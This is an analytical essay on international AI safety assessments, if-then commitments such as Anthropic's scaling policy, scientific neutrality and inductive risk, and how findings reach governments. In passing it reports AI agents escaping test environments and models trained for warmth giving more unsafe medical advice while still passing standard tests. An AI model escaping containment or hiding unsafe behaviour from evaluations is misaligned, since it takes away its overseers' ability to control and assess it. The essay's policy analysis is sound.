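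The main weakness of incident reporting is that most reports come after the harm. For a rare catastrophe, the first report might describe the event the government wanted to prevent. Reporting near misses would help, but only if someone noticed them and had a reason to report them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that when people download an open model and run it themselves, its developer may not be able to see how they use it.

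Outside testing makes governments less dependent on developers' own accounts of their systems. The Panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which undergo rigorous independent assessment. AI companies design most of their own safety tests.

The main weakness of outside testing is that a good result may be weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk isn't necessarily low just because testers failed to find it, especially if they had limited access to the model. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. A government that relied on those scores could have approved the less safe versions.

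### If-then commitments

Another approach is to decide on the response before the evidence arrives. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer whose AI model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if they aren't ready. In the paper's main example, the capability is guiding a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably prevented users from getting this help, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

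People who disagree about the future can still agree to such a commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never appear can expect to pay for little more than the tests. In the worked example, the commitment is a form of waiting with the response planned in advance, so less time passes between the evidence and the action, and *q* is lower.

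It is hard to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The ideal experiment would be to give ordinary people the model and see whether they could build one, but running it would be irresponsible. Researchers can substitute a harmless task that presents similar challenges, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most tests only check how well a model answers questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly is probably far from dangerous, but a good score doesn't establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

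Developers can allow for this uncertainty by applying the safeguards when a model seems close to the dangerous capability, before anyone has shown that the model has it. Similarly, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. Leaving such a buffer lowers the risk of acting too late but makes false alarms more common.

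Buffers have not solved the evidence dilemma, which if-then policies were meant to deal with. Anthropic (2026), which adopted such a policy in September 2023, reported that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

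Anthropic also promised more than it was eventually willing to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company revised this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

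Anthropic explained this partly by saying that no company could meet some of the stricter requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces safety goals that are public but non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that another version followed less than six weeks later.

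The original policy had some success. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters for requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the main weakness of a voluntary if-then commitment is that the company can change it just when it becomes hard to keep. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this point about an earlier revision in May 2025. Some observers thought that Anthropic had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification.

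Many other companies never made a firm promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had committed to stopping development if their safeguards proved insufficient. Four companies scored 50%, the highest of the group, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, whereas xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

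Making if-then commitments legally binding would help a company pause without losing ground to domestic rivals that ignored the same danger, though foreign rivals might still gain an advantage. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggested that regulators might enforce such commitments but warned, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that even regulation might be "too hard to enforce across the board". A law would not make ambiguous test results clearer, so lawmakers would have to decide what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

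One option is to reverse the burden of proof. Bengio notes that some approaches to managing risk require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Ambiguous results would then delay a release. However, Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists can't yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A strict regulator might therefore have to block almost every frontier model, while a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence. The approach makes most sense for a few capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, where wrongly approving a model could do far more damage than wrongly delaying one.

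## Informing policy without recommending it

The Report can set out the arguments for making developers prove that their models are safe, but it may not recommend that governments require this. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, reports must be "neutral on policy issues" and make no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues repeated the ban on recommendations in the 2026 edition and added that neither the Report nor its Expert Advisory Panel endorses any particular approach to regulation.

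Staying neutral is much harder than following the rule against recommendations. Writers can follow that rule just by leaving out sentences about what governments should do, but to be neutral they must also avoid steering readers towards a policy through their choice of facts, words and examples. A text that listed every known harm of a technology and none of its benefits could steer readers towards a ban without mentioning one.

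### Why the rule exists

The officials who wrote the rule against recommending policy did not explain it, but one advantage is that people who disagree about policy, such as Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, can work on the same text. They could agree that there is little evidence of how well safety measures work in practice, but would probably not have agreed on a law. Governments also benefit, because they can nominate experts to the advisory panel without committing themselves to any policy. The panel has nominees from China, the EU, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine.

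The rule also leaves decisions to governments. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to decide how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Bengio and colleagues note that acceptable levels of risk may vary between regions because institutions, cultures and politics differ. A single recommendation might therefore suit only some countries.

A third reason is credibility. According to a report on communication from the IPCC, the panel's credibility rests on policy neutrality, and even a perceived departure from objectivity could undermine it. People who dislike a recommendation have a motive to doubt the findings behind it.

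The rule does have a drawback, mainly for governments with few experts of their own. An official in a ministry without AI specialists could learn a lot about the risks from the Report and still have little idea what to do next.

### The IPCC's version

The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", including information on options for limiting climate change and adapting to it. This adds a duty to be relevant, which the British rule on neutrality does not mention. The IPCC's principles also require neutrality but allow reports to deal objectively with factors that affect particular policies. A report may therefore compare a carbon tax with subsidies for wind power, provided that it recommends neither.

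IPCC authors have another advantage, because governments have already agreed on a target. As Bommasani notes, the Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C. The authors can tell governments how far emissions would have to fall to meet that target, without recommending a new one.

Governments have set no comparable target for AI. The 2026 edition's executive summary contains a similar conditional statement, that "risks must be effectively managed" for AI to realise its full potential. But governments have not agreed on what effective management would be, so the statement gives ministers no definite target.

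The UN General Assembly borrowed the IPCC's formula for the UN Panel, whose annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) explains that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Assembly's resolution does not use the word "neutral". This makes the Panel's rule slightly looser than the Report's, because a text can favour a policy without prescribing it.

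### Where description ends

The 2026 edition applies the Report's rule in its section on risk management, which it calls "descriptive", with policy recommendations outside the section's scope. Like other sections, it ends with "Challenges for policymakers", which identifies problems that governments face but does not choose solutions.

One of these problems is that policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their systems. The writers add that researchers and policymakers "have discussed" more systematic incident reporting as a possible way to help. Several more steps would turn this into advice:

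| Statement | Type of claim | In the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers know little about how developers test and monitor AI | Finding about the present | Yes |
| Researchers and policymakers have discussed incident reporting as a possible remedy | Description of a debate | Yes |
| Compulsory reporting would help governments decide which risks matter most | Prediction | No |
| This benefit would justify the cost to companies and regulators | Value judgement | No |
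| Governments should make reporting compulsory | Advice | No |

The writers could have said more without breaking the ban on recommendations. A prediction about the effects of compulsory reporting is a claim about evidence, so they could have assessed it without supporting such a law. They may have held back because they had little evidence. Elsewhere in the section, they note that new legal requirements in places such as California and South Korea are too recent for anyone to assess their effects in detail.

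Readers may still take a description as an endorsement. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the Report "highlights practical approaches", including if-then commitments, to reduce serious failures. But the section itself lists these commitments alphabetically among other practices, warns that not every method will suit every developer, and calls the effectiveness of the company frameworks built on them uncertain.

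### Near-advice from the UN Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closer to giving advice in its *Preliminary Report*. It wrote that a "balanced approach to AI governance" would combine binding laws with softer measures such as codes of ethics and technical standards. This is effectively a recommendation, because few governments would want an unbalanced approach. The evidence for it is also weak, since the Panel found that the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments is rarely measured.

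The Panel also called for more sustained discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists, and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. It said the platform would add to existing forums, not replace them. This may be a good idea, especially for countries that the current forums leave out. But the Panel is a UN body, and a government that prefers another host could reasonably feel that the Panel had taken sides. A comparison of the possible hosts, including who could take part and what each would cost, would have been just as relevant and more neutral.

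### Inductive risk

Removing such sentences would not remove every value judgement from an assessment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their ordinary work. The argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough.
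3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is partly an ethical question, so scientists have to make ethical judgements.

Rudner's example was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want very strong evidence before accepting this because a mistake could kill people.

In *Inductive Risk and Values*, Douglas (2000) revived this argument using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. *Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The problem begins before scientists reach a conclusion. In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes scientists less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm.

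How strong the evidence must be before an assessment states that a danger exists depends on the losses from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the danger exists, *M* the loss from missing a real danger and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Stating that the danger exists has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving the statement out has an expected loss of *pM*. Including the statement is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

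| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Probability above which to state the danger |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as high | 90% |
| The same | 50% |
| Nine times as high | 10% |
| Ninety-nine times as high | 1% |

Two writers could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether it justified the statement.

The UN Panel made such a judgement about translation. After describing medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, it concluded that AI systems are "not ready for use in high-stakes settings" without proper adaptation, constraints and testing. This seems sensible, but readiness depends on how much harm a wrong translation would do as well as on error rates, so the same system might be acceptable for restaurant menus. It also depends on what would happen to a patient who had no translation at all.

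### Leaving the threshold to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose an assessment gave a 20% probability that an AI model could help a novice build a biological weapon, without recommending a response. A government that considered a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm would act, while one that considered the two equally bad would not.

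Reporting probabilities would suit an international assessment well, because its readers have different things at stake. But critics doubt that probabilities remove the need for value judgements. Henschen reconstructs the exchange in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*. Rudner had already suggested that giving a hypothesis a probability of 20% means accepting a second hypothesis, that the probability is 20%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability amounts to accepting such a hypothesis. Douglas later objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities.

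Henschen does not think this objection defeats Jeffrey. Henschen also defends the philosopher Isaac Levi's separate claim that scientists need only decide what to believe, and that value judgements are necessary only for deciding how to act.

Assessment writers, however, have to decide what to publish as well as what to believe. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even though Rudner's original argument was flawed. One reason is the form in which they communicate. Suppose an IPCC author thinks the probability of an outcome is between 85% and 95%. The author has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", which starts at 90%. "Likely" might make readers too relaxed and "very likely" might make them too worried, so the author has to consider which mistake would be worse.

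The Report has a similar problem with sources that have not been peer reviewed, because no rule about sources can minimise both the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real danger. If the writers exclude a doubtful preprint about a dangerous capability, for example, they lower the first risk but raise the second.

Jeffrey's advice is still useful where good estimates exist, but such estimates are rare for the most serious risks of AI. In other cases, writers can explain how much evidence they required and why. Tucker and colleagues recommended that the UN Panel use standard terms for confidence and uncertainty, and present competing scientific views with the reasons for each. Readers with different values could then more easily see where they would have reached a different conclusion, though the text would still not be free of values.

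Governments also disagree about where science ends and policy begins. The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram uses increasingly intense colours to show how the risks of climate change grow with temperature. In one round of review, a reviewer for the US government found the chapter behind the diagram too prescriptive, while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C limit that politicians were then discussing.

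### Widening or narrowing the choice

Even if complete neutrality is impossible, an assessment body can try to leave governments with a real choice. In *To assess or to advocate*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes two roles for a neutral body. A *science arbiter* answers policymakers' factual questions, such as whether extreme weather has become more common. An *honest broker* addresses policy questions by clarifying, and sometimes widening, the range of options and explaining the costs, benefits and obstacles of each. An advocate, by contrast, tries to narrow the options to a preferred one.

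The Report mostly acts as a science arbiter. Its section on risk management also partly acts as an honest broker, with four tables that list 37 practices. But most of these are things that companies can do, and the tables include little about costs. They omit government licences for AI developers and compulsory liability insurance. This may be because the writers wanted to describe current approaches and, as they warned, the tables were not exhaustive. However, the tables do include fishbone diagrams, a method of tracing the causes of an accident that researchers have so far only proposed for AI incidents.

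Adding licences and insurance as options would not have broken the rule against recommendations. An honest broker could have listed them alongside the option of relying on existing laws, with the evidence for and against each. Choosing which options to include would still have required some judgement, but leaving out a major option can influence a decision as much as praising one.

### Criticism from both directions

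Some critics think the assessments are too alarmist. Ciarán Seoighe was an early one, objecting to the interim edition's negative tone. In February 2025, weeks after the first full edition came out, US Vice President J.D. Vance rejected the focus on safety altogether. Bommasani quotes him as telling the Paris summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Vance was criticising the summits' agenda, not the Report, but a government that shares his view may consider any assessment of AI risks one-sided.

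Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risks, and gives much less attention to inequality and the harms of existing systems. They also note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

The text only partly supports the complaint. Four of the eight headings in the Panel's main chapter on the evidence concern who controls AI, which countries and languages it serves, who can influence its development, and human rights. In discussing risk, the executive summary covers harms that are already happening, including child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, before possible catastrophes. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its subjects. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it is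 important or because of who was on the Panel.

They also think the Panel undervalued existing rules such as the EU's AI Act, and worry that this could encourage governments to intervene recklessly. Their example is the June 2026 US order that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the *Preliminary Report*, so the Panel could not have caused it, but it shows the kind of intervention they fear.

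Others, including Maria Ressa, find the same text too cautious. Ressa called it the "floor" of the members' concern. People who share this view might also suspect industry influence. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four members out of 40 who work mainly for large US technology companies. There is no evidence that these members weakened the text.

An assessment criticized from both sides may still be unbalanced. It could overstate one risk and understate another, in which case both groups of critics would be right.

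### The Chair as advocate

Bengio's public campaigning makes suspicions of bias harder to dispel. Besides chairing the Report and co-chairing the Panel, he is co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. LawZero is a nonprofit that researches safer forms of AI.

Two days after the Panel released its brief on AI agents and loss of control, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that "we must act now". Bengio proposed that governments license frontier AI and require liability insurance, the two options missing from the Report's tables. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it.

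The speech was much more alarming than the 2026 edition's judgement on loss of control, probably in part because AI agents have escaped from test environments since February. But no evidence about these incidents could show by itself that licensing was the right response. That also depends on what licences would cost, whether they would work, and how much risk a society is willing to accept.

The speech could affect how people read the assessments. Opponents of licensing may dismiss sound findings because they associate them with Bengio's campaign. Supporters may assume that the experts behind the Report and the Panel share his policy views, which many may not. Bengio mentioned neither post in the speech, so listeners had to work out whether he was speaking for anyone else.

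The IPCC (2016) requires people who speak for it officially to present facts from its approved reports and "refrain from public statements that could be interpreted as advocacy". In separate guidance, the IPCC asks them to be careful about expressing personal opinions on climate change in public. The IPCC also recommends training on the difference between speaking for the organisation and speaking in another capacity.

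The British rules for the Report and the General Assembly's resolution on the Panel contain nothing similar. The British neutrality requirement applies to the reports, not to the people who write them. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, but this status doesn't determine what they may say in public.

A rule would not fully solve the problem. Pielke complains that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, promoted wind and solar power at the 2024 climate summit and encouraged countries to join a pledge to cut methane emissions. Silencing a chair would also have drawbacks. Bengio knows the subject unusually well, and governments may want to hear his views on policy. Readers can also look for bias more easily when they know what a chair thinks.

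The existing safeguards rely mainly on involving other people. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any other individual. Its writers and advisers include people, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of policies based on catastrophic risks. The UN Panel's 40 members have to reach a broad consensus.

These safeguards give some protection against biased conclusions but less against a biased choice of subjects. The Report differs from the speech, which suggests that Bengio does not simply write his own policy views into the text. However, as Chair he has the final say on the Report's scope, and the 2026 edition concentrated on the frontier risks he campaigns about. In his foreword, he attributed this change to extensive consultation and a wish to complement the UN Panel's work. Publishing a summary of that consultation would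 let others check how much support the change had.

The UN Panel's procedures are also unfinished. Oweke points out that governments left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to decide the Panel's rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Bengio therefore helps write the rules that would apply to his own advocacy. The Panel could avoid this problem by having all members except the co-chairs vote on a rule about public statements.

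The launch of the *Preliminary Report* offers a model for such a rule. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), António Guterres drew the political lesson himself, then left Bengio and Ressa to present the findings, citing respect for the Panel's independence. When Bengio wants to draw political lessons, he could begin by saying that he is speaking personally, and make clear which claims come from an assessment and which proposals are his own.

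## How findings reach government decisions

Bengio and Ressa left the political lessons of the *Preliminary Report* to others, so someone else had to take its findings to governments. At the launch, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the UN Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Ressa hoped the report would bring the UN's member countries "together to the same reality". Whether agreement on the facts changes what governments do depends on who receives the findings and what powers they have.

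| Route | Who receives the findings | What they can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Ministers and heads of delegations | Refer to them in speeches and non-binding declarations, or announce measures at home |
| Expert Advisory Panel | The governments and organisations that nominated the advisers | Brief ministers and publicise the findings |
| AI safety institutes | Government scientists who test AI | Choose what to test and improve the tests |
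| Legislatures and regulators | Lawmakers and officials | Write definitions and duties into law, and enforce them |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Delegations from UN member states, companies and civil society | Discuss cooperation and compare national approaches |

The Report comes out shortly before the AI summits. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* presented the 2025 edition as a "global handbook on AI safety" for the meeting in Paris. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the next edition was to inform discussions in India later that month. Ministers at a summit have the authority to act, but they have had only a few weeks to read the Report, and its findings compete for attention with whatever they came to promote. In Paris, J.D. Vance came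 to talk about opportunity. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, called it "clearly a positive development" that the summits had moved on from safety (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

Findings can also reach governments less publicly through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are supposed to promote them in their own countries. How well this works probably depends on the member. The July 2025 membership list included Canada's Chief Science Advisor and the chief scientific adviser of the British ministry responsible for AI, both of whom can reach ministers easily. Mexico's nominee was the managing director of a company. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone.

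The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials have since updated for the new edition, shows how a government summary can change the Report's message. It correctly states that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. After summarising how AI might develop by 2030, it adds that this uncertainty highlights a "further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. Few people would object to that conclusion, but it is closer to advice than the Report's own wording.

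AI safety institutes have the staff to use the technical findings, for instance to design tests that models are less likely to recognise. It is harder to get the results to the people who make decisions. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five leading developers. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a June 2026 executive order on access to models before release put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. The centre's parent body has only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether the new arrangement will use the centre's tests.

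### Three kinds of use

An assessment can change a decision, change how officials understand a problem, or justify a decision they have already made. Researchers who study science advice often call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Governments can use a finding to change a decision, to understand an issue differently, or to justify a decision, and each use leaves different evidence. If a finding changed a decision, there should be an earlier plan, a different later plan, and some sign that the finding caused the change. A change in understanding is more likely to appear in definitions, categories and the questions officials ask. Justification is the easiest to recognise because the decision came first.

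We can't tell from a citation alone whether the Report changed an official's mind or the official cited it because a document with over 100 expert contributors looks credible.

Some ministers' statements at the launch of the 2025 edition were probably examples of justification. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said that safety "must be baked in from the outset" and that the Report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed. However, the British government had commissioned the Report and set up an AI safety institute more than a year earlier, so it almost certainly already thought that safety mattered. The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, called safety a foundation for trust and adoption. This suited her government, which was about to host a summit on trust and adoption.

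UN officials have used the UN Panel's work in a similar way. In UN News' *'The science is here'*, Amandeep Gill, head of the UN's digital office, described the Panel's findings on inequality as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Independently verified" is an overstatement, since the Panel reviewed existing studies and did not repeat them. Governments also often set aside well-supported findings, so "impossible to set aside" is a hope.

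Findings that only justify an existing position can still be useful. A minister who already wants to fund an AI safety institute may need an authoritative source to protect its budget from a sceptical finance ministry. In that case the Report would help to preserve a policy without changing anyone's mind.

Similarity between a policy and an assessment is even weaker evidence of influence than a citation. The American order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The United States had declined to back the 2026 edition of the Report and may well have reached the idea independently, through its own concerns about cybersecurity. If Kenya or Chile had adopted the same measure, observers might have been tempted to give the Report some of the credit, because it discusses testing before release at length.

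### Traces in laws and codes

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows how findings could take practical effect. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security.

Developers who sign the Code must list the systemic risks their model could pose. They must take account of relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its panel of independent scientists, and other initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That clause doesn't name the Report, but the Office could presumably endorse it too. If it did, a signatory that ignored a relevant risk described in the Report would find it harder to claim it had followed the Code.

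Companies could also use the Report without any endorsement. The Code calls for companies to gather information that does not come from their own model. It suggests literature reviews and forecasts of trends in computing power and efficiency, both of which the Report contains.

The strongest link between the two texts is Bengio. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs as independent experts nine months before they finished. Bengio therefore led one of the drafting groups while completing the 2025 edition of the Report. He very likely used some of what he learnt from one job in the other, but he might have given the Commission the same advice if the Report had never existed.

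One passage in the Code resembles the evidence dilemma. It applies the precautionary principle to risks on which scientific data are incomplete, and directs developers to consider where current trends are leading. But the precautionary principle has been part of EU law since the 1990s, so the resemblance does not show that the Report influenced the Code conceptually. The AI Act had also imposed the main duties on developers before the first full edition of the Report appeared.

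The Report's role in policy is better documented in California. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for a report on how the state should govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took its definition of artificial general intelligence from the Report, and Bengio reviewed a draft. It took no position on any bill but set out principles for lawmakers, including whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

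California later passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that includes rules on incident reporting. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised in July 2026, participants discussed how these rules drew on both the Californian report and the International AI Safety Report. This influence is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The borrowed definition shows that the Californian report drew on the International AI Safety Report, but not that the idea of incident reporting came from there, as aviation and medicine had used it for decades.

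Some participants at the same meeting said that the Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law, where it guides work on tracking those risks. If they are right, this would be a good example of conceptual use, because risk categories can affect which incidents officials count. However, the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, and the summary does not name the law. Anyone relying on the claim would first need to compare the Chinese text with the Report and with older Chinese rules.

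None of these cases shows a government abandoning one policy for another because of an assessment. They fit conceptual use better, and much of that use seems to happen through people who worked on more than one of these documents. Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Report and the Californian report. Anka Reuel helped write the Californian report and was a vice-chair for the EU Code, while Markus Anderljung was also a vice-chair for the Code and reviewed the Californian draft. In such a small group, ideas may pass between the documents in any direction, and the Report may record a view that its writers would have taken to the EU and California anyway.

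Better records would make the influence of findings easier to trace. The Californian report has a chapter on the feedback its writers received and the changes they made. If regulators published a similar account when they revised a draft rule, and named the finding behind each major change, researchers could tell whether a piece of evidence had changed the rule or had only been cited.

### What environmental assessments suggest

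Governments have much longer experience with scientific assessments of the environment than of AI. Watson and Gitay (2004) compared several environmental assessments in *Mobilization, diffusion and use of scientific expertise*. They judged the ozone assessments and the IPCC's work on climate very influential. They thought the Global Biodiversity Assessment was also excellent science, but that it had limited impact on international policy because no one with authority had clearly asked for it.

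Robert Watson chaired the IPCC until 2002, so this is an insider's judgement. The comparison also involves only a few assessments, which differed in much more than their mandates. For example, protecting biodiversity might have been harder than protecting the ozone layer even with a perfect mandate.

Watson and Gitay found that assessments needed more than a clear mandate. Decision-makers had to take part from the beginning, and the process had to be open, present different points of view, and cover ways of managing risks as well as the risks themselves. Watson and Gitay recommended that future assessments answer specific questions from the bodies that would use them. Where environmental treaties existed, their scientific committees gave the experts a regular way to present findings to negotiators.

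AI assessments meet some of these conditions much better than others:

| Condition | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | A statement by the countries at Bletchley | A General Assembly resolution, though the United States opposes the Panel |
| Decision-makers involved from the beginning | Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Governments set the mandate but have no part in drafting |
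| Covers risks and ways to manage them | Yes | Yes |
| Presents different points of view | Yes, but not always with reasons | Partly, because members dropped points on which they disagreed |
| Answers specific questions from its users | No, the Chair decides the scope | No, the resolution sets only broad subjects |
| A treaty body that receives the findings | None | None |

The last two conditions are probably the most important ones missing. Without treaty negotiations on AI, no one needs a precise question answered by a certain date. The Global Dialogue could partly make up for this by sending the Panel a few questions each year, such as which tests of dangerous capabilities countries could accept from one another.

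Even influential assessments do not always lead to action. Watson and Gitay wrote that governments had often failed to develop and carry out policies based on the findings of assessments other than those on ozone. By 2004, for example, the IPCC had changed how governments understood climate change and what they negotiated about, but not what most of them did about emissions.

Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem to regulate. Governments could list the substances that damaged the ozone layer and agree to stop making them. Hardly any government wants to end the development of general-purpose AI, and the same model may help a doctor in one country and a criminal in another. An AI agreement would have to specify acceptable safeguards, which are harder to define than a list of chemicals.

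Environmental and AI assessments also differ in speed, and the environmental evidence favors a slower pace than most advice about AI does. Watson and Gitay thought broad assessments should come out every five to ten years, partly because governments would struggle to turn more frequent findings into policy. The Report and the UN Panel issued six publications between October 2025 and November 2026. AI changes too quickly for a ten-year cycle, but a small ministry may not have anyone who can read six assessments in 14 months, let alone act on them.

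### The United States and global governance

The United States, the country with the most influence over frontier AI, has stepped back from both series. It no longer has a nominee among the Report's advisers, who come from 29 countries and three international organisations (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the Report but declined to back the final version. The reason is unclear, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about it. The officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been following a general policy of leaving international bodies. Disagreement with global rules does not fully explain the decision, since the Report's advisers give only technical feedback and endorse no policy.

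American objections to the UN Panel are better documented. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus in August 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was opposing the plan at the Security Council a month later. In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position.

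Ukraine supported the Panel but withheld its vote, objecting to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour, but told the new members that people would use their reports only if they trusted the Panel's independence, and asked them to publish their working procedures.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The representative argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

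Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the case more fully in New Delhi. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs. In his view, rules based on speculative risks protect large companies, which can best afford to comply, and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control could become a tool of tyranny. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose benefits he believed the world had abandoned out of fear.

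(The point about compliance costs is the usual explanation for such an effect. Kratsios himself asserted only that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents".)

Kratsios said that a lack of public trust was one of the main limits on the use of AI in America, and that earning that trust required policies to safeguard the public interest. The administration wanted rules for particular industries and uses, and wanted Congress to help protect children, workers and intellectual property.

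The United States is open to some international cooperation on AI. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how much to cooperate. Brookings notes that the United States signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, although it had refused to join the one from Paris. It also prefers to choose its partners. In June 2026 it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement in favour of AI-led growth.

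The strongest American argument is that countries differ. A rule that suits a country with several frontier developers may be useless or expensive in one that has none. The suspicion that the assessments are a first step towards global rules also has some basis, since António Guterres has said that governments should use the Panel to build common rules. A government that opposes such rules therefore has a reason to oppose the Panel for supplying the evidence for them, even if the Panel has no power to regulate.

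The case is weaker as an objection to the evidence itself. Cyberattacks and deepfakes, two of the harms Helberg wanted to coordinate on, appear prominently in both assessments. The United States could use those findings without accepting any global rules.

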